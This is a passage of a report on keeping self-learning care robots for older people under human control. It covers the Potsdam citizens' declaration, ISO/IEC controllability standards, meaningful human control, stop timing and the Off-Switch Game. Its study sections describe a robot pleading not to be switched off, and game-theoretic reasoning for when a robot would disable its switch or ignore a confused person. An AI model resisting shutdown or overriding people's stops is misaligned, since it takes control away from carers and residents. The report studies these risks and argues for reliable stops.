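# Keeping self-learning social robots under human control in the care of vulnerable people

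## The demand that learning care robots stay controllable

In June 2024, twenty-one residents of Potsdam, near Berlin, adopted a declaration with twenty demands on the use of robots in the care of older people. In the twentieth, they ask people who use AI in care to do so with sensitivity and responsibility, especially when a system is self-learning, meaning that its behaviour keeps changing after delivery as it learns from data gathered in use. They also demand that self-learning social robots "always remain controllable".

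Social robots, in this sense, are machines used mainly to interact and communicate with the person in care. Such a robot may tell stories, lead exercises or respond to being stroked. Many of the people around it are frail, and some have dementia. If its behaviour also changes as it learns, the robot may behave somewhat differently in autumn from when staff approved it in spring. The demand that it stay controllable is therefore understandable, but rather hard to define.

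### How the declaration came about

The declaration came out of a citizens' conference, where laypeople read up on a contested subject, question experts and then write recommendations. A medical ethics team at the University of Potsdam ran the conference as part of E-cARE, a project meant to produce an ethics guideline for socially assistive robots in elderly care. Germany's Federal Ministry of Health funded the project from 2022 to 2025. Universität Potsdam's *Erklärung Potsdamer Bürgerinnen und Bürger zur Robotik in der Altenpflege* (2024) contains the demands and an account of the procedure.

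The city administration drew the addresses of 3,500 adults at random. Each adult got a letter of invitation, and 62 replied. The organisers drew 25 of them by lot, stratified by age, gender and previous contact with care. Four dropped out, and the 21 who finished were between 21 and 75 years old. Because fewer than 2% of those invited replied, the group probably leaned towards people interested in care or robots, and a stratified lot among volunteers cannot correct for that. Nobody older than 75 took part, although many of the people who will live with these robots are over 75. The organisers describe a citizens' conference as an addition to the wider public debate, not a substitute for it.

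The participants met on three weekends between April and June. On the first weekend, they heard an introduction to the German Ethics Council's position on care robots, imagined elderly care in 2050 and decided what they wanted to ask. The research team then proposed a selection from a pool of 18 available experts and put it to a vote. The participants noticed that the pool lacked a health economist, so the team recruited one. On the second weekend, they questioned 11 experts, discussed the answers without them and tried out four robots. The published list of experts and speakers includes nursing scientists, a professor of IT law and the head of a care company, but also the chief commercial officer of navel robotics, which makes one of the four robots.

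On the last weekend, five small groups wrote the text. They began with more than 50 demands and cut these to 20 over several rounds, with a trial vote to bring out objections. The participants required a two-thirds majority in the final vote, and all 20 demands reached it, 11 of them unanimously. The citizens did not aim for consensus, and they recorded their disagreement on some points, such as whether a person must actively agree to care with robots or only has the right to refuse it. The research team then edited the language and submitted its changes to the participants online. The citizens handed the declaration to the ministry on 15 July 2024, according to BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Citizens' Council on robotics in geriatric care*.

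This gives the demand some weight as the considered view of informed laypeople, but the citizens did not write it as a specification.

### Control, quality assurance and open interfaces

The citizens justify demand 20 by arguing that AI will spread in social robotics and that, as robots become more autonomous, it can become unclear whether the person or the machine is responsible. They conclude that responsibility must stay with people, but it is less obvious which people. Elsewhere in the declaration, they insist that care workers should not be liable for a robot's faults. They welcome the European Union's plan to put manufacturers at the centre of product liability, since faults are especially hard to prove in complex systems that keep developing. In demand 13, they ask for clarity on the new duties to update and monitor such systems. Legal responsibility would then lie mostly with the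 manufacturer, though a nurse or relative would be the one with the robot when it behaves unexpectedly.

The declaration does not define "controllable". In the technical sense, a system is controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning, but the citizens may have meant something broader. The German *kontrollieren* can mean to steer something and also, very commonly, to check on it. The declaration is also inconsistent about what must remain controllable. The chapter on future developments refers to social robots and the closing list to social robotics, so the demand could apply to each machine or to the technology as a whole.

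The citizens also propose three related kinds of control. A system must be able to shut itself down safely if a fault occurs. Demand 9 allows humanlike robots only under supervision where a person in care might fail to recognise them as robots. To prevent misunderstandings, the citizens also suggest fixed limits on the topics a robot may discuss, with suicide as their example. These controls are quite different, and a robot could satisfy one but not another. Suppose a robot has learned that a resident gets out of her chair if it repeats its request often enough, and now pesters her every afternoon. An automatic shutdown for faults would not help, because the robot is not malfunctioning.

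Two further demands concern ways to secure control. In demand 15, the citizens call quality assurance and standards indispensable for care robots, including imported technology. They want the established systems of certification and accreditation to cover both the manufacture and the use of the robots, with especially high requirements because the safety of people in care depends on them. In demand 17, they call for uniform technical standards for open interfaces, which are published technical connections that equipment and software from other makers may use. They want the legislator to create the framework together with the responsible standards bodies. They argue that robots, home-assistance systems, doors and lifts come from different manufacturers and have to exchange medical data and information for control and documentation securely and without loss.

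The citizens do not connect either demand with demand 20, though a connection is plausible. A test before sale covers the robot as delivered, so if the robot learns, somebody also has to vouch for behaviour it develops after the test. An interface through which a lift and a robot exchange signals might also let a care home log what the robot does or stop it, but it might give an intruder a way in.

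### What a socially assistive robot is

These robots go by several names. *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* (Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues, 2007) defines socially assistive robotics as the overlap between robots that assist people and robots that interact with them socially. The robot must help through social interaction, without physical contact, and serve a goal such as recovery, training or learning. The definition therefore covers a robot that talks a patient through arm exercises but not one that lifts the patient out of bed. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, the E-cARE team (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) uses "social robot" as the general term for both robots that connect people with each other, such as the telepresence robot Giraff, and robots that people interact with directly. The team also requires a physical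 body, which rules out an avatar on a screen.

The parts are easiest to see in an old, simple robot that Matarić and colleagues built to encourage stroke patients to use a weakened arm. A laser scanner tracked the patient's legs, sonar helped the robot avoid obstacles, and a sensor strapped to the arm measured its movement. The control software applied a simple rule to these measurements, giving a reminder if the arm had been idle for a while and praise if it had been active. A speaker played recorded or synthetic speech, a wheeled base carried the robot after the patient, and a camera on top could turn towards the patient or shake like a head. The robot also kept a record of progress for the therapist.

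Nothing in the published description of this robot involves learning. The researchers set its voice and persistence for each run, so anyone who disliked its manner could change the setting. Its weakness was its sensing. One task was to put magazines on a shelf, and a patient discovered that raising an arm without a magazine earned the same response, and enjoyed doing this as a game. The researchers then counted the shelved magazines as a check. This flaw is minor in a robot with fixed rules, but a robot that learned from the same signal could come to treat an empty-handed wave as success.

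Recent robots have the same basic parts as earlier ones but far more capable software. Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, name better sensors, pattern recognition and generative AI among the advances. They also recommend personalisation, meaning both that users can choose settings such as the robot's voice, speed or language and that the robot can adapt its support as the person's needs change. The difference matters a good deal for control, because a user who has chosen a slower voice can switch back, but may not notice an adjustment the robot has made from past reactions.

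A robot can also involve the user in decisions to varying degrees. Olatunji and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the robot proposes an activity and waits for the user to agree, and another in which it announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the user objects. The first keeps the user better informed but requires more talk, while the second depends on the user being able to follow the announcement and object in time.

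Part of the robot's software may run on a remote server. In discussing data protection, the citizens mention language models in social robots that store or process data outside the European Union. They prefer local data storage where possible and call for a stable internet connection with a backup. A cloud service also lets a company change how the robot talks without anyone in the care home touching it.

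The four robots at the Potsdam conference were Paro, Pepper, Navel and the ROMI Workerbot. The citizens note that speech-based robots can contain self-learning systems, but they do not say which of these four do. Paro is a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound but does not speak. Its learning is narrow. It learns to respond to a name its user gives it, and it tends to repeat behaviour that led to stroking. Pepper is a talking humanoid. Leineweber and colleagues point out that in care it mostly runs games such as bingo and leads exercises, so "entertainment robot" might be the better term. Such programs do not require the robot to learn during use. Navel is meant to encourage conversation and train memory. Whether a conversational robot of this type learns during use depends on its software. Its language model may be frozen, meaning that its makers trained it by machine learning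 but it no longer changes in use, while a separate memory of each user keeps growing. A buyer would have to ask the manufacturer which parts change, and ask again after an update.

### Robots in care in 2025 and 2026

Few reliable figures exist on how many of these robots are in use. Hochschule Zittau/Görlitz's *Veranstaltungsbericht Robotik in der Pflege* puts the number of Navel robots in daily use in German care facilities at about 100, a figure that comes from the manufacturer. Even if it is right, it is small for a country of Germany's size.

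China seems to be moving faster, though the evidence comes from news reporting. In August 2026 the state newspaper Global Times reported from a nursing home in Shenzhen that has used robots since 2019. Robots there recite poems, lead tai chi, play Chinese chess and listen to residents' stories, and a wheeled one folds clothes and delivers supplies. The manufacturer UBTECH told the paper it had more than 10,000 pre-orders for a new series of humanlike robots, but that is the company's own figure and doesn't show how many robots care homes are using. An analyst at the market research firm IDC said in the same report that large-scale practical use was still developing.

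The home's vice president, Wang Yuanyuan, also said that the robots had improved markedly because they had been trained in real situations and feedback from their tasks was used to keep optimising them. This is close to the self-learning that worried the Potsdam citizens. Her remark does not make clear whether each robot changes on the spot or the makers collect the data, train a new version and distribute it. In the second case, someone could at least test the new version before residents encounter it.

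There is even less evidence about long-term effects. Olatunji and colleagues reviewed 42 papers, 21 of them on socially assistive robots for older adults, and criticised the field's reliance on short-term tests. Berlinger (2026) notes in *Building a Companion*, an August preprint, that longitudinal datasets on older adults' use of AI tools do not yet exist. This gap is a problem for robots that learn, because a trial lasting an afternoon or a week may end before the learning has changed much.

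The problem of control is most acute in private homes, where there is usually no trained colleague in the next room. The citizens cite official German statistics for 2021, when 16 percent of people in need of care lived in full-time residential homes, while relatives alone looked after 51 percent at home and relatives together with outpatient services another 21 percent. Demand 2 is that developers build social robots for home care too. Karaosman (2026) systematically reviewed the field in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* and found limited attention to ethical and legal aspects.

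### The missing guideline and the project's review

The declaration was supposed to feed into the ethics guideline that E-cARE was preparing for the ministry. *Citizens' declaration on robotics in geriatric care* (Sakowsky, 2024) lists, among the project's questions, which ethical principles should guide the use of robotic assistance. A guideline could have turned "always controllable" into something a care home can act on. As of October 2026, more than two years after the handover, the guideline does not appear to have been published, although a version may exist inside the ministry. Its requirements for control are therefore unknown.

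The project has published its review of the ethical literature. Leineweber and colleagues searched databases in early 2023, analysed 248 publications and sorted what they found into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions. The hazards for society include fear of robots with too much power, but most of the issues concerning control are among the 13 unsettled questions. These include how much autonomy robots should have, if any; whether they may act without consent to protect someone; who decides when a person is cognitively impaired; who is responsible for what the robot does; and whether to restrict control of the robots, or access to them, to reduce the risk of harm. The last question complicates the Potsdam demand, since it implies that control in the wrong hands is itself a danger.

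The review is descriptive and does not try to answer any of these questions. Some authors it covers warn that care workers may end up as supervisors of their technical aids, a problem the citizens hardly discuss. If a robot is to remain controllable at all times, somebody has to find the time to supervise it. The review also reports that no pertinent standards exist for the use of social robots in care settings, and demand 15 is meant to close much the same gap. None of the 13 questions mentions learning. The literature search ended only months after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the authors were writing about robots with a fixed repertoire. A year later, the citizens were already asking about robots that learn, which most of that literature did not cover.

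## What controllability means

In the technical sense, a system is "controllable" if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. This definition comes from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard for AI terminology published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

The definition does not specify who intervenes, how long the intervention takes or whether it comes in time to help. A robot would arguably count as controllable even if a technician had to unscrew a panel to reach its only stop switch.

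The standard also defines "autonomous" narrowly, as describing a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight (ISO/IEC, 2022). A system that runs without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". By this standard, a robot that leads an exercise class by itself is automated. The word "autonomous" is often applied to care robots in a much looser sense, so a buyer who reads that a robot is autonomous learns almost nothing about who can control it.

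### States, transitions and control points

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) turns the definition into a framework. It covers all kinds of AI systems, not care robots specifically, so the care examples below are this report's own illustrations.

To be controllable, a system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A robot that obeys every command but gives no sign of what it is doing is therefore not controllable, and neither is a robot that displays its status in detail but cannot be interrupted.

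A state is a stage of operation. For a care robot, the states might include waiting, talking, leading a resident along a corridor and charging. ISO/IEC recommends that every state be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough for tests, be visible to qualified people (through logs, for example) and be reachable through defined operations. A controller can find out the state by requesting values from the system, receiving its signals or watching what it physically does. A nurse in a corridor mostly has to rely on watching, which is often not enough because a robot leading a resident to lunch looks much like one leading her to the street.

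ISO/IEC distinguishes between whether a state is safe and whether the system is working as specified. A robot that fails to start the bingo game is malfunctioning but endangers nobody, while a robot that takes a resident into the garden on schedule in freezing weather is working as specified but is unsafe. The specification defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts uncertain states as unsafe. This rule is strict for machine learning because, as ISO/IEC itself acknowledges, nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so some states may always remain unidentified. Taken literally, the rule means that the maker of a robot that runs on such a model can never present a complete list of the robot's states.

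A transition from one state to another can start with a controller's command, a condition to which the system responds automatically, or an outside event. The specification distinguishes sufficient conditions, which bring about the change on their own, from necessary ones, without which it cannot happen. This distinction matters for a stop button, because pressing it should be sufficient to stop the robot. If the robot must also finish its sentence or reach a server first, pressing the button is necessary but not sufficient, and the person pressing it may not know that.

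Once triggered, the system starts the internal operations for the change, and sometimes it then has to adapt to how its surroundings react. A robot that halts while a resident is holding its arm must do this, because she is still moving. If the transition fails, the system may return to its original state and either try again or stay there. After a failed stop command, this means that the robot carries on with what it was doing. Some side effects are also permanent, since a reset that restores the software does not calm a resident whom the robot has frightened.

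The controller acts through control points, such as a switch, a software function or a receiver for signals. The span of control is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. A claim that a robot is controllable must therefore specify who can control it and for what purpose. A night nurse may be able to use the stop switch but not change which subjects the robot raises, while a manufacturer 500 kilometres away can change that setting but cannot reach the switch.

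ISO/IEC requires the controller to be authorised but deliberately leaves open whether it is a person or another machine. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and one that provides the control. A separate watchdog computer that halts the robot when a sensor fails would therefore satisfy the definition, even with no person in the building. This fits the citizens' wish for safe automatic shutdown, but the definition does not ensure that responsibility stays with people, as they think it must.

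### Handing over control, and testing whether it works

ISO/IEC calls a change of controller a transfer of control. One controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The transfer does not in itself change what the robot is doing, so a nurse who has just taken over still has to give a command to change it.

Controlling a robot takes time, energy and materials, and affects the surroundings. According to ISO/IEC, a transfer of control should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and hardly interrupt either the system or the person. The biggest drawback in a care home, which a laboratory test would miss, is probably that the nurse who goes to deal with the robot has to leave the person she was washing or feeding.

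Uncertainty can arise on both sides of the transfer. The robot's software may not register that someone has taken over, or the nurse may believe that she has control while the robot is still steering itself. ISO/IEC asks designers to remove or at least reduce this uncertainty. In the worst case, the system enters an "out of control state", in which it can no longer receive or execute instructions. The specification lists interrupted communication, defects, lack of resources and security problems among the causes. A robot that takes commands only over the building's wireless network could enter this state whenever the network fails.

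ISO/IEC also holds that control can and should be tested. For control to be effective, the controller must be able to apply it through the right control points and with acceptable side effects, and it must work as intended. The specification provides for functional and non-functional tests, for validation, including in retrospect, and for sample documents to record the results. For a care robot, a functional test might check whether the robot stops when someone presses the button, and a non-functional test might measure how long it takes to stop. Neither test would be very informative unless the people who will be on duty took part, because a stop that works for an engineer at a test bench may fail in a corridor at night.

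### Safety, predictability, explainability and oversight

People easily confuse controllability with several other good properties, most obviously safety. A talking soft toy may be harmless even if its only control is an on-off switch. A heavy robot with excellent controls can still roll over someone's foot before anyone reacts.

In the car industry, controllability means something closer to safety. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the road vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines it as the driver's ability to avoid a particular harm by reacting in time. The standard has four classes, from C0, where control is easiest, to C3, where it is hardest. Because this definition includes time and outcome, the same car can receive different ratings for different hazards. This is closer to what a family would mean by a controllable robot. However, a person with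 dementia is not the attentive driver that the standard assumes.

For driverless cars, the paper proposes looking instead at the vehicle's own ability to fall back to something safe, which it calls transferability, and at predictability, or how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Predictability supports control because a carer who can anticipate what a robot will do has more time to respond. It is still separate from controllability, since a robot that recites the same poem at the same hour every day is predictable even if its off switch is broken.

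Explainability means that people can find out why a system did something. People can stop a robot without an explanation, and ISO/IEC considers controllability especially useful where the technique behind a system cannot provide full explanations. But to correct a robot, people need to know what is causing its behaviour. A carer who wants it to stop pestering a resident needs to know whether the cause is a timetable, a setting or a learned habit, or she may change the wrong thing.

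Human oversight means that named people watch a system and can intervene in it. It is broader than controllability, which ISO/IEC describes as a technical prerequisite for oversight. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a legal analysis in French, divides oversight into understanding, monitoring and intervention. Controllability makes intervention possible, but a care home must still provide people who understand the robot and have time to monitor it.

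It is difficult to decide how closely users should have to monitor a robot. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that the power to review and the power to intervene are inseparable, and that continuous human control requires review. It also sets the goal that users should not have to monitor AI in detail or intervene repeatedly. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict. A nurse who has watched a robot behave well for three months will sensibly watch it less, and may come to trust it more than its reliability warrants. She is then less likely to be watching when it first goes wrong.

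### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and sets a moral standard. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that the outcome of whatever the system does can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

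These conditions identify problems that a working stop button does not solve. One example is the robot that has learned to pester a resident until she gets out of her chair. Her carers want her to move for the sake of her health, but on a day when she is exhausted, her health is a reason not to ask again. If the robot keeps asking because repetition has worked before, it fails the tracking condition, even though anyone in the room could switch it off. Conversely, a robot might satisfy tracking when nobody is able to intervene, because its designers took the right reasons into account beforehand. Meaningful human control therefore does not require someone to be ready to intervene at all times.

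Engineers at Delft University of Technology have tried to make these abstract conditions usable. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties, which co-author David Abbink describes in the TU Delft interview *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). First, people must define a moral domain of operation, that is, the situations in which the machine may act by itself and those in which a human must take over. Second, the people and the system need compatible ideas of the task, their roles and the desired result. Third, a person's responsibility must be in proportion to their actual ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, the system's actions must be linked to at least one person who is aware of being morally responsible.

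The property concerning proportion is the most relevant to care. Abbink warns that humans may serve as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when automation fails in a situation it cannot handle. He also reports driving-simulator studies in which participants held the driver responsible even when they knew that the driver could not reasonably have intervened. If relatives and managers think the same way about a night nurse, giving her a stop button could make her position worse, because they would blame her for accidents that the button gave her no real chance to prevent.

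Abbink conceded in 2023 that no one, including those at Delft, had yet translated all of these properties into practical system design. For now, the concept of meaningful human control can guide questions about a care robot, such as who is responsible for its persistence, but a buyer cannot demand a test certificate showing that the robot is under such control.

### Three acts of control

"Intervening" can mean stopping a robot, correcting it or taking it over. These actions place different demands on the robot and the person, and a robot may allow one but not the others.

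Stopping means that the robot ceases what it is doing. It is the simplest of the three and needs the least knowledge, but it still requires design decisions. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), which deals with software agents, points out that a good interruption also depends on what happens to actions under way or just finished. The system could abort at once or complete the current step, and some steps may need to be undone. For a robot halfway through handing over a cup, aborting at once is probably the wrong choice.

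Correcting a robot means changing what it does while leaving it in operation. This is closest to what engineers mean by control, which is comparing the actual output with the expected output and acting on the difference. A carer might redirect the robot to the lounge, lower its volume or forbid it to mention a resident's late husband. If the carer only switches the robot off for the night, it will mention him again in the morning unless somebody has changed the rule, setting or memory that led it to do so.

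Taking over means that a person directs the robot herself, for example by steering it or speaking through it. This is the most demanding act. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists a qualified human operator, two-way communication and monitoring information as requirements for remote control. A care home that relies on takeover thus needs a trained person, a stable connection and information about what is happening around the robot, all at the same time. If any of these is missing, the robot should be able to stop safely on its own.

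### Sixty seconds to the door

People can control a robot only if they can intervene in time. In an invented example, a robot leading a resident with dementia to the lounge takes a wrong turning. At the resident's walking pace, they will reach an unlocked exit to a busy road in 60 seconds. The robot has a takeover function, and the carer on duty knows how to use it, but she is in another wing and may not be able to take over before they reach the exit.

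| Step | Time needed | Time since the wrong turning |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the wrong route | 5 s | 5 s |
| The alert reaches the carer and she reads it | 10 s | 15 s |
| The carer walks to the robot | 180 s | 195 s |
| The carer takes over | 15 s | 210 s |

She takes control after 210 seconds, when the resident has been outside for two and a half minutes. The robot may well have been controllable throughout by the ISO/IEC definition, because it displayed its state, would have accepted instructions, and had an authorised controller. Yet the carer never controlled what happened. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for medical-device regulation, distinguishes direct control, where the device waits for the user after each task, from supervisory control, where the device acts and the user can step in. It classes an arrangement like this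 one, where the user cannot step in in time, as "no control".

Better software would hardly help the carer here. Even if detection, alert and takeover were instant, the carer would take three times as long to reach the robot as the resident would take to reach the door. To arrive in time, the carer would have to be within 30 seconds of the robot, which a home with one person on duty for two wings cannot guarantee. The robot could instead lead residents at less than a third of their usual pace, but few would put up with that.

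A remote stop helps, but it gives the carer control only over the robot, not over the danger the robot helped to create. Suppose the carer needs another 10 seconds after reading the alert to look at the camera image and press a button. The robot then halts after 25 seconds, with 35 seconds to go. The resident may wait next to it for the three minutes the carer needs to arrive, or she may walk on to the exit by herself.

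The most effective measures in this case work before anyone reacts. The software could make the robot stop and turn round as soon as it detects the error, or the home could bar the robot from leading residents into corridors with an unlocked exit. In practice, a moral domain of operation would consist of limits like these. People still exercise control by setting them in advance.

The numbers would have to come from measurements in the home itself, and the home has to plan for the slow cases rather than the average. If a carer usually needs 40 seconds but four minutes when she is lifting somebody out of bed, the figure to use is four minutes.

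### People who do not press the button

The carer in the example at least wants to stop the robot. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, examined what happens when a robot objects to being switched off. Their final sample had 85 participants, almost all students, with an average age of just under 23.

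Each participant spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they liked pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly selected the robot's replies. For some participants, the robot joked and talked about itself, while for others it was matter-of-fact. At the end, a voice from a loudspeaker told them that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of the participants in each group, the robot then begged them not to and claimed to be scared.

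Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Whether the robot had been chatty did not significantly affect this decision. Those who switched it off despite the plea hesitated for an average of 10 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds without a plea. People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, after a plea from the matter-of-fact robot, perhaps because the sudden emotion did not fit its earlier manner. Some who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

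The study establishes that one sentence spoken by a robot can weaken a technically flawless control. A manufacturer can leave such sentences out of a script. If a language model composes the robot's speech, the manufacturer would also have to test whether the model produces them unprompted. The study does not show that almost a third of people would let a dangerous robot carry on, because the participants had no reason to switch Nao off and the announcement gave them a choice. They were also young and had known the robot for ten minutes. A resident who has talked to a robot every day for a year might find switching it off much harder, while an experienced nurse might not hesitate at all.

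Another result from the same experiment may matter more in care. Of the 71 participants who tried to switch Nao off, only 36 succeeded on the first attempt, while 27 needed two or three attempts and eight needed between four and seven. Eleven participants needed help from the experimenter. Users have to hold the button to shut Nao down, because a short press only produces a status report. The participants were healthy students, and the experimenter had explained this to them shortly beforehand. An 85-year-old with a tremor would presumably do worse, and in an emergency there is no experimenter to ask.

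Mala Bhargava, who writes about consumer technology, suggests a simpler switch in a 2026 column for Mint. It would cut the power to the robot's movement and would not depend on Wi-Fi, a cloud service or the robot's software. European machinery law also requires an emergency stop. Such a switch deals with the out-of-control state described by ISO/IEC because the robot does not need to receive and process a command. It also bypasses any objection, as long as someone is close enough to press it and willing to do so.

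### When stopping is not safe

Cutting the power works well for a machine whose only danger is its movement. An industrial arm without power is usually in a safe state. It is less clear that cutting the power is safe when somebody is talking to the robot.

If a robot is stopped while talking to a resident with dementia, it may fall silent in the middle of a reply and its head may drop. She may think that it has died, or that she has done something to it. If she is very distressed, the stop has led to an unwanted consequence, and by the wording of ISO/IEC TS 8200 the silent robot is not in a safe state. A manufacturer that has never tested a sudden silence with such residents does not know how they will react, and under the specification, uncertain states also count as unsafe.

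One answer is to stop different functions in different ways. The wheels and arms could halt immediately, while the voice ends with a short sentence, for example that the robot needs a rest and that a carer is on her way. The robot would alert the carer at the same time. The closing sentence should be a fixed recording, separate from the software that generates conversation, because that software may be the reason for the stop. Sometimes the voice also has to stop at once, for example if the robot is telling a resident that her daughter has abandoned her. A home might therefore want both a normal stop with a closing sentence and an emergency stop that cuts everything immediately.

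The safe state of a care robot depends on where it is, what it is doing and who is with it. A wheeled robot that halts in a doorway blocks the way out, and a two-legged one may fall over if its motors lose power. When a robot stops in a corridor, a resident who was following it is left there, perhaps without knowing where she is. A single off position will not be safe in all these situations, but designers can define a few safe states in advance and test them with residents.

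### The off-switch game

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that a robot obeys when someone presses the button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked under what conditions a robot that pursues a goal would have a reason to let a person switch it off. They were concerned that a system which maximises some measure of success has an incentive to prevent people from switching it off, even without a built-in instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot succeed once it is off.

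"The Off-Switch Game" models the problem as a game with one robot and one human. The robot has an action in mind and three options. It can carry out the action and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which by definition is worth zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. The model assumes that the human has a better idea of this but cannot write it down completely.

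For example, suppose the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better as long as the robot considers it possible that the action is good and possible that it is bad.

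Real people make mistakes. Suppose now that the human judges correctly with a probability of *p*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with a probability of *p*, and a bad one slips through with a probability of 1 − *p*. The expected value of waiting is

0.6 × *p* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10*p* − 4.

At *p* = 0.9, waiting is worth 5, still far more than the 2 from ignoring the human. At *p* = 0.6, the two are equal. If the human's decisions are no better than chance (*p* = 0.5), waiting is worth only 1, so a robot that maximises expected value does better by ignoring her. Below *p* = 0.4, even switching itself off would be better than asking.

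The threshold of 0.6 equals the robot's own confidence that the action is good because, in this simple version, with equal gains and losses and an action that is more likely good than bad, waiting is better than acting only if the human is right more often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 90 percent sure should therefore wait only if the human is right more than 90 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a completely certain robot has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up, makes the same point, that a robot has less incentive to let itself be switched off if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

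The original paper has a more general formula for a robot whose belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting, Δ, is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises as the action becomes better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty (σ²) is therefore a reason to wait, but only to the extent that the human's decisions reflect what is good for her. If she presses the button at random, E[π′] is zero and there is no reason to wait.

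This result is awkward for the care of confused people. The paper's example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The researchers write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They add that the argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the problem is limited reasoning. By the same logic, a robot should defer to a resident who cannot walk but thinks clearly, and could have grounds to ignore one with advanced dementia. But the resident with dementia may be right that the robot is frightening her, and pressing the button may be her only way to make it stop.

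The game is a model, and today's care robots can obey a switch without making any such calculation. It involves a single decision, and the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the human's use of the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that with other sources of information, a robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn more and decide afterwards. Their formula for human error also assumes that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, which is doubtful for people with dementia. Still, the model identifies a real risk in any robot whose software weighs a user's instruction against its own estimate of what is good for her. "Disabling the switch" includes every means of preventing a shutdown, including a plea like Nao's.

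This supports a fixed rule for robots around people who may be confused: when someone presses stop, the robot stops, whatever its software has calculated. Nobody can measure *p* for a resident reliably, and it may change between morning and evening. A robot that estimated *p* would in effect be deciding whose wishes count. The robot's confidence may also be wrong. If it estimates a probability of 0.6 that the action is good but the true figure is 0.3, acting has an expected value of −4, while waiting for a human who is right only half the time has an expected value of −2. The paper gives designers similar advice, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct. But it does not recommend maximum uncertainty, because a robot that doubts everything is of little use.

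The objection to a fixed rule is that the robot also obeys mistaken stops. In the example, a resident with *p* = 0.5 loses 1 point on average compared with having a robot that simply acts, if the robot's estimate is correct. In a care home, she might switch off the reminder to drink on a hot day, or halt the robot on the way to the toilet because she has forgotten where they were going. Another resident might press the button on a robot that is not with him. If mistaken stops happen ten times a day, staff will be tempted to tape over the button, which would leave nobody able to stop the robot.

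The objection is serious, but it applies mainly where a stop does lasting harm. In the game, switching off has a value of zero, and a care home can try to make real stops nearly as harmless. If every stop puts the robot in a state that residents tolerate and alerts a carer, a mistaken stop only delays a reminder and takes a few minutes of the carer's time. Where even a short interruption would be dangerous, as with medication that cannot wait, the home should not leave the task to a robot that a confused person can stop.

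## What learning changes and how it can be limited

A stop button should work the same way a year after delivery as on the first day, but if the robot learns, the behaviour that the button interrupts may have changed by then. How much this weakens human control depends on which part of the robot changes, who can see the change and whether anyone can reverse it.

### Five ways a robot can change

If a robot's model is frozen, its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, stay the same in use. There are no learned changes to undo, and the model running months later is the same one that was tested. Its behaviour can still shift within a conversation, because each reply depends on what both sides have said so far. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) reports that language models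 drift towards giving information and help even when instructed to make small talk. In an invented example from the paper, a care home resident asks a robot how it would spend a fine weekend, and it answers with the temperatures. This drift normally ends with the conversation, since the next one starts from the same weights.

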